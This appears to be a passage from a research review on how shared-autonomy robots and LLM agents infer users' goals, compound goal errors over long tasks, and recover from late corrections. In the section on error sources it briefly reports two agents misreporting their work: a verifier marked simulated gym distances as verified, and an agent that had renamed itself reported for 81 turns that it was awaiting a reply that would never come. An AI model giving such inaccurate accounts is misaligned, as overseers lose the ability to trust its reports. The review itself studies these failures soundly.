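One remedy is to have the robot build the list itself, and Belsare and colleagues tested a version that did this by finding the objects on the table with a camera on the robot's wrist. It used the same confidence measure and 80% limit, but its list included the third object. People needed significantly less time and joystick input than with the incomplete list. In a simpler task of moving two objects, the camera version was faster than a plain joystick and at most about 10% slower than a version that the researchers had given every location. Three of the 18 participants still preferred the plain joystick in every task.

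A camera can list objects, but a user's goal may be an action, such as opening an oven or wiping a plate. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose likely goals from a description of the scene and revise them as the task went on. The user's joystick input changed the probabilities of these goals in the usual way, with two safeguards. If the user's pushes matched none of the proposed goals, the robot handed back full control. No goal's probability could go above 95%, so old evidence could not build up without limit. In the cup and bowl example, where each push multiplies the odds by 1.5, eight pushes would always be enough to overturn a wrong guess.

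Twelve people did a series of tabletop tasks with this system, a plain joystick and two rival systems. One rival, CASPER, guesses what the user wants, waits for confirmation and then carries out the whole skill by itself. It often guessed wrong, and users had to keep overriding it until it proposed the right goal. People succeeded more often and finished sooner with the system from Fu and colleagues, which shared control throughout. As in the gift-wrapping study, continuous input wasn't the only difference between the systems. Both had the same skills and language model, but the one from Fu and colleagues also guessed goals more accurately, which explains part of its advantage.

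The other rival, SAPS, let users state their goal aloud, which should have removed most of the uncertainty about what they wanted. They still succeeded only about 67% of the time in a scene that was new to all the systems, and users complained that SAPS often resisted their inputs. With the system from Fu and colleagues, users had to steer through each new task entirely the first time, because the robot had no skill for it. The software then wrote a skill from the recording, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded. Much of the users' steering here corrected how the robot carried out the task, and this was still needed when the system knew the goal.

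Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the new system. Its success rate and completion times were about the same as with a plain joystick, but people spent less time steering. The results for *Assistron* are similar. In a long task of rearranging objects, users took 325 seconds with help and 306 without, and their success rate was 91% with help and 96% without. But with help, they had to steer or speak only 56.5% of the time. People who were slow with the plain joystick gained the most. In both cases, users corrected the robot well enough to do roughly as well as they could alone, with less effort.

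### Weak and misleading input

Even when the right goal is on the list, evidence for it takes time to accumulate. Farhadi and colleagues tested their predictor on 194 recorded cursor movements. Its best guess was wrong 25% of the time a quarter of the way along the path, 9% at halfway and about 1% at three quarters. The robot therefore has to help cautiously at first. In their study of 12 people steering a cursor around obstacles, the software took 28% of control at the start and 74% later. Participants reached the target in 98% of trials, compared with 72% without help and 87% when they set its share themselves. The screen also showed them which goal the software had inferred, which may explain part of the gain.

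The researchers' tests with robot arms used simulated users. In one test, the simulated user chose the right movements, but the researchers added 30% random noise to them. The system's help doubled the number of targets reached per minute, from 2.4 to 4.8. This shows that the system can compensate for unsteady movements, but not that it can recognise a goal from a noisy signal, because the noise affected only how the simulated user carried out the movements.

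Using several recent inputs together makes a predictor less sensitive to noise but slower to detect a change of mind. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the robot's planned movement with the user's latest push and with the last six, and combined the results. They had 12 people reach for stationery on a desk. In some trials a sound told them to switch to another item halfway, and in others they had to switch and then switch back. Ordinary shared autonomy saved time compared with no help, but it didn't bring the user's and the robot's directions closer together. When people switched back and forth, the directions differed more than they did without help.

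Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to users being unable to see the robot's goal estimate. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes the same problem. A user may keep steering after the robot has understood, and may not notice a wrong guess until the arm has clearly gone off course. Correction then starts late, even though the user has been holding the joystick all along. To address this, Chen and colleagues made the arm move more easily towards the robot's guess and resist other directions. This reduced the disagreement, and ten of the 12 participants preferred it. But when the robot's confidence was high, the system also pulled the arm towards the guess, so some of the new agreement may have come from users giving way to the robot.

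People also change how they steer once they notice the help, which makes their input harder to interpret. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024), 24 people played a game in which they moved a spiked ball to pop bubbles. In one version, the arrow keys didn't move the ball directly and only changed the software's estimate of which bubble the player wanted. Ten players said they pressed keys more or less at random, and eight said they pressed very little. The software still treated every key press as evidence of a goal. Players popped more bubbles in this version than in any other, but only because every bubble counted. If a player had wanted one particular bubble, random key presses would have sent the ball to the wrong place.

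### How much control the user needs

Aronson and Short also tested whether people could succeed against help that was always wrong. In a public walkway, 30 people used a robot arm to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The robot's three goals were empty points around the cups, so no user input could make it guess correctly. With control split equally between the user and the robot, people grasped a cup in 42 of 120 attempts, or 35%.

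The researchers then changed the difficulty according to each person's score. The 16 people who had succeeded at most once in four attempts got 80% of the control and a robot that moved at half speed. Their successes rose from 9 of 64 attempts to 61 of 64. Practice seems to explain little of the improvement, because the nine people who repeated the original setting went from 18 successes in 36 attempts to 16. The five best performers got only 20% of the control and a faster robot, and dropped from 15 successes in 20 attempts to 10. Control and speed changed together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Both probably matter, since a slower arm gives the user more time to react. People could overrule a robot that never learned what they wanted, but how often they succeeded depended heavily on settings the designer chose.

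All of this evidence comes from small groups. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024 and found that 41 had fewer than two participants and the rest had a median of 10. The user studies described here had 10 to 30 participants, many of them students, and most of the tasks took a few seconds to a few minutes. Results could be better or worse for people who depend on an assistive arm every day, since they would have more practice but their input would often be weaker or noisier.

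Constant input therefore makes correction likely but doesn't guarantee it. The user's steering keeps giving the robot new evidence, but this helps only if the software can change the part of its model that is wrong. When it can't, the user has to override the robot. Fu and colleagues made overriding easy by giving the robot only 10% of the control, even when it was confident of the goal, but this also limits how much work the robot can take over.

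## How does a wrong goal guess compound when no one is correcting it?

When nobody is correcting the agent, a wrong guess about the goal does more damage because the agent keeps working. In the quarterly-report example, the agent chose calendar quarters, but the worker wanted fiscal ones. Suppose the company's fiscal year starts in February and its sales from January to July were 6, 4, 4, 7, 5, 5 and 4 million dollars.

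The agent uses its first two actions to open the sales database and list its columns. In the third, it misreads the request and groups sales by calendar quarter, getting 14 for January to March and 17 for April to June. It formats the table and confirms that the monthly figures add up to the quarterly ones. Around action 12, it draws a chart showing a 21% rise. It looks for the cause, finds that April was a strong month, and adds a chart of April sales by region. In its last few actions, it writes a summary saying that sales grew 21% in the second quarter, led by April. In fiscal quarters, sales fell 7%, from 15 (February to April) to 14 (May to July), and April belongs to the earlier quarter.

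Only the third action involved a choice about the goal. Every later action is what a competent analyst would do with that table. A misspelled column name or a region missing from a chart would last an action or two, until an error message or a mismatched total exposed it. The goal error lasts to the end. Even a test the agent wrote, which might check that the second quarter starts on 1 April, would rest on the same assumption and pass.

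*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar failure among its examples from database work. Asked to show "churned users", an agent counted everyone who had not logged in for 30 days, but the organisation had its own definition of churn. A query like that can run without errors and return a believable list.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on data analysis in which later work depends on earlier work. Its 68 tasks were built from public data-analysis notebooks and had about 33 requests each. Accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first. Most failures came from building on earlier errors or losing track of the current filters and definitions. Later requests also tend to combine more earlier results, which explains some of the drop. The agents received a user request at every turn,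 but the requests were written in advance and didn't respond to the agents' mistakes. Frequent input therefore doesn't correct an agent's mistakes unless the user is reacting to its work.

### The constant-error model

The simplest model of a long task gives every step the same chance *e* of going wrong. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the run, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability

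(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | Length at which half of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | about 693 steps |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this model to show that once a language model is accurate, a small further gain per step makes much longer tasks possible. Others often use it to argue that long tasks are hopeless. The paper presents it only as an illustration, and the paper's experiments contradict its assumption of a constant error rate. The researchers gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors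 by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

Runs can also succeed despite errors, which the model doesn't allow for. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. In the successful runs, 4% to 14% of steps were wrong, depending on the benchmark.

The main problem with applying the formula to goal errors is that it covers small risks that recur at every step, and misreading the instruction isn't one. Suppose the agent misreads 10% of instructions at the start, and tasks take 30 steps. With an execution error rate of 5% per step, 19% of runs give users what they wanted, and about one in eight failed runs contains a goal error. With a rate of 0.1%, 87% of runs succeed, and almost four in five failed runs contain a goal error. Better execution makes the agent more useful,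 but it doesn't reduce the misreadings, so they are present in a larger share of the failures.

### Errors that grow with the square of the horizon

A better-known result on compounding comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell considered a learner that trains only on recordings of the expert. If the task is driving, the recordings show a car in the middle of its lane, because the expert keeps it there. If the program drifts to the edge of the road, it is in a situation the recordings don't cover and may make another mistake.

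Let *ε* be the learner's chance of error in situations that the expert would reach, and let *T* be the number of steps. Each step costs at most one unit. The chance that the learner makes its first mistake at any given step is at most *ε*, and in the worst case every remaining step then goes wrong too. Adding this up over all the steps gives an extra cost of at most

*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1),

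which is roughly *εT*²/2. Ross and Bagnell state the bound as *εT*². With an error rate of 1%, a learner that never recovers from its first mistake gets about 4.2 steps wrong out of 30, on average, and 15.2 out of 60. Doubling the length of the task makes the damage nearly four times as large. If every mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.6.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011, called DAgger, from which the robot system BlenDAgger takes part of its name. The learner acts, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation that the learner reached. The learner trains on these labels as well and tries again. The extra cost is then at most about

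*u* × *T* × *ε*,

where *ε* is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If *u* is 3 and *ε* is 1%, the bound is 0.9 for 30 steps and 1.8 for 60, so it grows in a straight line.

This guarantee holds only if the expert labels enough rounds of attempts, the training method improves steadily over those rounds, and some policy available to the learner fits the labels well. It also requires *u* to stay small as tasks get longer. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the task even if the expert takes over, then *u* grows with *T* and the bound is quadratic again.

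The worst-case arithmetic also applies to goal errors. An agent that adopts a wrong reading and never drops it will waste every step from then on. If the only ambiguity is in the original instruction, the expected waste is the chance of misreading it times the length of the task, so it grows linearly with length. If the work keeps raising new choices that the instruction didn't settle, such as whether to count refunds or which currency to use, longer tasks have both more chances to go wrong and more steps to waste. The expected waste can then grow with the square of the length, until most runs contain a wrong choice.

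The driving program fails because it is in an unfamiliar situation, whereas the agent is familiar with calendar-quarter tables and handles them well. Developers already train many agents by reinforcement learning on the agents' own attempts, which should help them recover from execution errors but can't teach them which quarters this worker had in mind. An expert labelling the agent's actions would also need to know that, and only the worker, who has left, does. The robot arm's user supplies such labels during the task, because every push shows what they would do from the arm's current position.

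Nobody seems to have proved a comparable bound for goal errors in software agents. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over long horizons.

### How errors cluster in real runs

For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues collected 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, which they call computer use, 565 on repairing software and 102 on analysing biological data. Two people independently marked the first wrong step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the first two scored 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. For software and computer use, the researchers also took labels for every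 step from existing collections such as *CodeTracer* (2026) and checked them. They used language models to sort the mistakes into types, but not to determine what counted as a mistake.

| | Software repair | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average length of a burst of errors | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |

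The burst lengths in the table follow from the percentages if the chance of an error depends only on the previous step. The bursts are short, and in software repair the step after a wrong one is more often right than wrong.

The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% also overstates how much one error causes the next. More than half of the runs with full labels contain no errors, which lowers the 3.0%. In the software runs that do contain an error, roughly one step in ten is wrong, so 40.4% is about four times the average for those runs. Errors would also cluster in harder runs even if no error led to another. The researchers asked two language models to judge which mistakes were new and which followed from earlier ones. According to the main judge, the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. This supports the idea that errors lead to more errors, although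 the two models agreed only moderately well.

How far a goal error appears to spread depends heavily on the labelling rule. Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, so their labels don't show the spread. Under that rule, the quarterly report might contain one wrong step followed by 27 correct ones, or no wrong steps at all. Fan and colleagues mark every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects it, so their labels show the spread by definition, and the same report would have 28 wrong steps in a row.

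Even by the stricter definition of a mistake, the last step was correct when judged by itself in about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs. In about 43% of all failed runs, the annotators found no single mistake that decided the outcome.

These runs contain few goal errors like the calendar-quarter one. Rahman and colleagues listed 88 types of failure in advance, including guessing a wrong default for an ambiguous instruction when the agent should have asked. None of the 6,967 mistakes they classified were of this type. This probably reflects the choice of tasks, which come from automatically scored benchmarks whose instructions have to be clear enough for a program to mark the result. The cascade figures are therefore good evidence about faulty plans and commands, but only indirect evidence about agents misreading what users want.

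### Where the errors came from

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors back to their source in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Nearly all the tasks were questions that required web searches, files or code. Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field record, following a written protocol. The researchers report no check of these records by human annotators, but they compared the results with existing human labels for 88 of the runs, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The step where Claude placed the error's origin was within one step of that label in 59% of runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that a later step acted on.

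The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came another 67% of the run later. In a 30-action task, the mistake would occur around action 5 and surface around action 25. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite a separate study of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

Some of the 95 failures were goal errors. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that did the work never saw the real question. They could not have found the mistake by checking their answers against their instructions.

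In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually retried or made a new plan, which tended to change the next action but not the belief behind it.

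The study shows that a run can fail even when the evidence against its mistake is already on record. It can't show how often agents use such evidence well, because the sample contains only failures. An agent that noticed the contradiction and fully fixed the error would probably have succeeded, so its run would not be among the 95. This selection also helps explain why none of the responses fully removed an error.

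### Rereading its own work

A language model chooses each action based on the text of the task so far, much of which is its own earlier output. Halfway through the quarterly report, the label "Q2 (April–June)" might appear dozens of times in queries, tables and chart titles, while the worker's request appears once. If the model treats its own labels as evidence of what the worker wants, it makes the mistake that the fork system avoids by not counting the arm's own movement as evidence of the user's goal.

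Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case of a belief that survives this way. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent had understood the goal but held a false belief about whom it had asked, which it repeated in each status report.

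Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's past errors cause new ones. In the running-total task, they replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured whether the model added the next number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a fully correct history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

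Making the models larger didn't remove the effect, but letting them reason before answering did. Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing older turns from the context also helped models without a thinking mode. Telling models to recheck earlier totals worked less well, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

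Rereading isn't always harmful. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a simple counter that they wrote down and read back at every step, when their only task was to add one. An agent that writes "quarters are calendar quarters" in its notes will presumably follow that note just as consistently, which helps if the note is right.

A wrong goal guess may also be harder to correct by starting over than a wrong total. In the running-total task, a model that ignores its old answers can still find everything it needs in the list of numbers. But an agent that reconsiders the quarterly report returns to the same ambiguous request, and may well choose the same default.

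Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied a situation closer to this one, in which a model must start with part of the instruction missing. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and in later messages gives the number of snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models had the full instruction at the start. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their full-instruction score, so the splitting itself did little harm.

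Early answers seem to be part of the problem. In the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that waiting helps, because models may answer early on different problems from those where they wait. But the programs also contained traces of earlier guesses. Even correct final code was 27% longer than code written from the full instruction.

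Another test gives the most direct evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with all the pieces in one message and 59.1 when they arrived one at a time. When the user ended the gradual conversation by restating every piece, the score rose only to 76.6. The model then had all the information together, as in the single message, but its context also held the earlier exchange and its own attempts. That history accounts for the remaining gap of about 14 points, though the test can't separate the effect of wrong guesses from that of extra length.

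Reasoning didn't solve this problem, though it had solved the one with running totals. The two reasoning models in Laban and colleagues' tests, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. Their answers were longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so today's agents may do better.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that guessing early is not simply a mistake, because a tentative answer gives a real person something to correct. The experiment's simulated users are passive and never tell the model that it has assumed something false, as a real person often would. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a picture of conversation, but a user who never objects is realistic for unattended delegation. The office worker helps even less than the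 simulated user, who eventually supplies every missing piece.

### Recovery, and what the files can reveal

Agents do recover from many mistakes, and how often depends heavily on the feedback they get from their environment. Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs with an identifiable first mistake. The rate was 72% for software repair and 19% for computer use. The researchers call these recovery rates directional because they rest on smaller samples than the cascade figures.

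Software agents overlooked the mistake as they reasoned in 76% of cases, while computer-use agents usually noticed theirs, so greater alertness does not explain the difference. Within each field, agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as those that did not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests in software projects, which show an agent that something is broken and later confirm the fix. A project's existing tests can even catch some goal errors, because their writers knew what the software should do. Tests that an agent writes during the task lack that advantage.

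An office offers few such tests, but the agent can find evidence of the goal in files. Suppose the agent starts out 80% sure that the worker wants calendar quarters, then opens a folder with the last four quarterly reports, all of which use fiscal quarters. If finding such reports is 20 times as likely when the worker wants fiscal quarters, the odds for fiscal quarters rise from 0.25 to 5, or a probability of 83%. In the cup-and-bowl example, where each push on the joystick multiplied the odds by 1.5, a user would need seven or eight pushes, or several seconds of steering, to shift the estimate that far.

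Files are still a weaker safeguard than a user. The agent has to open the folder and see why the headings matter, and no error message will prompt it to do so. The old reports may also mislead it if this one is for a different reader. A user who sees the arm swing towards the bowl will push harder, but a file does not respond, however far the agent's work has gone in the wrong direction.

Another model could read the record and look for evidence the agent missed. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that an independent judge could have caught the error in 74% of their failed runs, but the estimate relies on Claude's assessment of each run, and they did not rerun any with a judge in place. Finding mistakes in long runs is difficult. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs, the best model found it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the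 computer-use runs.

They then trained a small model for the job and used it to choose among several attempts at the same task, which raised the success rate on one terminal benchmark from 81.8% to 90.2%. The method works when at least one attempt is right. If an agent reads "quarterly" as calendar quarters every time, all of its attempts will share the error, and a judge that sees only the worker's request and the finished reports has no basis for rejecting any of them.

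## How much can a late correction still repair?

Suppose the office worker remembers the quarterly report halfway through the run and sends the agent one line explaining that "quarterly" meant fiscal quarters. Much of the agent's work is still useful. It has found the right database and columns, and regrouping the months takes one query. But the chart is wrong, and so is the explanation of an April rise that never happened. The agent has to find everything that depended on the old reading and redo it.

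Gulati and colleagues tested how much such a message helps at different points in a run. They used 84 tasks from the LHAW benchmark, each with information removed from its instructions. Of these, 36 came from MCP-Atlas (which tests the use of online tools), 30 from TheAgentCompany (a simulated workplace) and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro (which tests code repair). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 84 tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the MCP-Atlas tasks.

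Each model made three attempts at each task under seven conditions, for 6,048 runs in total. In one condition, the instruction was complete. In another, it lacked information that was never supplied. In the other five, a simulated user supplied the missing information 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, with a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." These percentages are based on the average number of actions the same model took when it had the complete instruction. The agents couldn't ask the user questions.

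### The commitment model

Gulati and colleagues expected the value of a correction to fall as more work came to depend on the missing information. They wrote this as

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

*V*(*t*) is the gain in success if the information arrives at action *t*. *C*(*t*), the agent's "commitment", is the share of its actions so far that depended on that information. In the quarterly report example, every action from the third onwards depends on the meaning of "quarterly". After four actions, two have depended on it, so at most half the information's value is left. At most 17% is left after 12 actions, and at most 7% after 27.

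The model predicts that information about the goal loses value quickly the later it arrives, because nearly everything the agent does depends on it. Information about inputs, such as which table holds the customer records, should lose value more gradually, since only some steps use it and the agent may find it by exploring. A late constraint might even do harm if the agent damages finished work while trying to make it comply.

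The formula assumes that the agent can't undo committed actions. That is true of a sent email but not of a table in a draft. At action 12 the agent could still fix the whole report, so a limit of 17% is far too low. The formula better describes work that nobody goes back to repair than work that could still be repaired.

### What the scores show

The table gives the results for goals and inputs as pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds. A "pair" is one task attempted by one model.

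| Missing information | Pairs | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
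| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The first row is the paper's main result. Providing goal information at 10% of the run was almost as good as giving a complete instruction, and by 70% it was no better than providing none. But the curve is based on 18 pairs. A score of 0.78 is 14 successes out of 18, 0.50 is nine and 0.39 is seven, so the drop between 10% and 30% is a difference of five pairs. The pairs also share tasks, because up to four models attempted each one.

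MCP-Atlas tasks are so short that 10% of a run nearly always rounds to the first action. The best score therefore comes from runs in which users correct themselves almost immediately, and the "10% window" may not apply to a run of 100 actions.

The evidence that information about inputs can arrive later than information about goals is weak. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information keeps its value for longer, up to about halfway through the run. The input scores do fall more slowly, but a complete instruction also raised them less, by 0.24 compared with 0.40 for goals. At 30% of the run, the message recovered about an eighth of that gain for inputs and a quarter for goals, and at 50% it recovered about a tenth for both. On SWE-Bench Pro, neither type loses its value consistently faster.

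In code repair, providing goal information 90% of the way through the run still raised the result from 0.46 to 0.71, about two thirds of the possible gain. Under the commitment model, this would mean that at most a third of the agents' actions had depended on the goal. It seems more likely that the agents revised work they had already done.

The scores on TheAgentCompany are too low to show a pattern. Even with a complete instruction, agents succeeded on only 20% of the goal pairs, and when constraints were missing they failed in every condition. Unfortunately, these office tasks are the ones most like the quarterly report.

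### Where the abstract goes further than the results

In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues write that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, late information of every type was better than none. Constraints given at 90% scored 0.68, against 0.56 without them. On MCP-Atlas, late goal information made almost no difference. The clearest case of harm is input information given at 90%, which scored 0.25 against 0.33 without it, a gap of about two pairs. In the body of the paper, the researchers say that neither benchmark supports the idea that late constraints do harm.

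They also present the results as evidence against the intuition that earlier is always better, but their results section concludes that it is, with no sharp cutoff. When they tested each timing for statistical significance, only goal and constraint information made a clear difference, and only when it arrived by 30% of the way through the run on tasks that are bound to fail without it.

The abstract attributes the timing effects mostly to the tasks, because the models' results correlate strongly. But that correlation is based on which tasks each model solved, so it could be high just because some tasks are harder than others. It is highest on TheAgentCompany, where timing had no visible effect.

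The samples are also smaller than they look. The 18 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and three models allow at most 54 task-model pairs, but the counts for the four types of information add up to 88. Some pairs must appear under more than one type, although Gulati and colleagues say that each appears only once. Several scores are also higher with a late message than with a complete instruction, which they attribute to chance and to the message being more noticeable than the same words inside a long instruction.

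### Why code repair may be more forgiving

Some of the difference comes from the experimental design. On some SWE-Bench Pro tasks, runs with a complete instruction averaged only one action, so all five messages arrived after the first action and their timing couldn't matter.

The rest probably comes from the work itself. An MCP-Atlas task usually has one correct sequence of tools, so a wrong choice at the start spoils most of the later steps. In one example, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet and the agents produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the message arrived at 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format. In a code repository, a late requirement often takes one more edit, and the agent can run tests, which Rahman and colleagues credit for software agents' better recovery from mistakes.

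But converting a finished JSON file for a spreadsheet should take only an action or two. If agents still fail when a late message asks for this, the cause may be that they don't reopen finished work, rather than that the work can't be repaired. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and a better agent would fix only the failure to reopen finished work.

### Wasted work and late questions

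Gulati and colleagues also measured what share of the actions taken before the message didn't appear in a run with the complete instruction. On TheAgentCompany, this share rose from zero when the message came at 10% of the run to 21.7% at 90%. For a 30-action task, that is about six wasted actions out of 27. In most office tasks, the agent has to open the same pages and folders whatever the user meant. The quarterly report is a much worse case, since 25 of its first 27 actions depend on the wrong reading.

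On MCP-Atlas the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%, and on SWE-Bench Pro the average rose from 0.7 to 10.4 actions. These are upper limits, because an agent can learn something useful on a detour. The 38.4% mostly reflects agents choosing a different first action. This did little harm, since goal scores at that point were close to those with a complete instruction.

In a separate test, three of the models could ask a simulated user for the missing information. Each ran 100 sessions on seven TheAgentCompany tasks.

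| | Sessions with a question | Average time of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

The researchers call this "natural" asking, but they warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Without that warning, the models would probably have asked less. One of GPT-5.2's questions was almost exactly the one the office worker needed: "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?" At 43% of the way through a 30-action run, it would come at about action 13, just after the agent had drawn the chart.

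Gulati and colleagues also write in their abstract that no model asks within the best window, but in their results GPT-5.2 on average asks inside the window for inputs. They derived the windows from scores pooled over all three benchmarks, while the questions come only from TheAgentCompany, where the timing of an answer hardly mattered.

### Interrupting web agents

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied corrections in web browsing. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. A language model rewrote each request to leave out a detail, include a mistake or add an unnecessary restriction, and wrote a later user message that supplied the detail, corrected the mistake or removed the restriction. The researchers checked that each message was necessary. By default, the message arrived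 60% of the way through the run that the agent had made with the faulty request.

The table shows the share of tasks that each of the six models completed the way the user ultimately wanted. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share and Mistral Large 3 the lowest.

| User's message | Opus 4.5 without it | Opus 4.5 with it | Mistral without it | Mistral with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
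| Revises a mistake | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
| Retracts a restriction | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

Late messages clearly helped. Retractions helped least, partly because an agent that obeys an unnecessary restriction can still reach the right answer. But no agent in the experiment received the correct request at the start, so the scores don't show how much the delay hurt performance.

One task asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent had already entered a starting point when the user asked it to start from Randyland, an art house in Pittsburgh, instead. In the failed run, it still reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point on the map and recalculated. The quarterly report could go wrong in the same way if the agent corrected the table but left the praise for April in the paragraph below it.

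Most successes came within about ten actions of the user's message. When the user added a detail, the average length of a run changed by less than one action, but the models wrote more, with an average of 38 extra tokens (pieces of words) for the model with the smallest increase and 1,699 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In tasks that Opus 4.5 completed both with and without the added detail, the model took about two fewer actions when it received the detail, so it was probably building on its earlier work. The largest increases in writing were mostly in runs that failed anyway. For each model, adding a detail turned a success into a failure in at most five of the 165 tasks.

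Zou and colleagues also moved the message to 20%, 40% and 80% of the run. Opus 4.5 completed 47% of tasks with the earliest message and 57% with the latest, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42%. Neither result looks like the steep fall on MCP-Atlas. The researchers' claim that late messages hurt smaller models more rests on unreliable evidence. Somebody probably copied rows by mistake, because the scores for Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at 40%, 60% and 80%, and Mistral's at 80% match Qwen3's.

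### An old misunderstanding or a new goal

In InterruptBench, the first request and the later messages together always specify the original task, so a "revision" corrects something the user got wrong at the start. Despite the paper's title, no user changes their mind. In a real change of mind, the office worker might want calendar quarters at first and switch to fiscal ones at action 15 because a manager has asked for them. The agent would have made no goal error until then, because its calendar-quarter table was what the worker wanted at the time.

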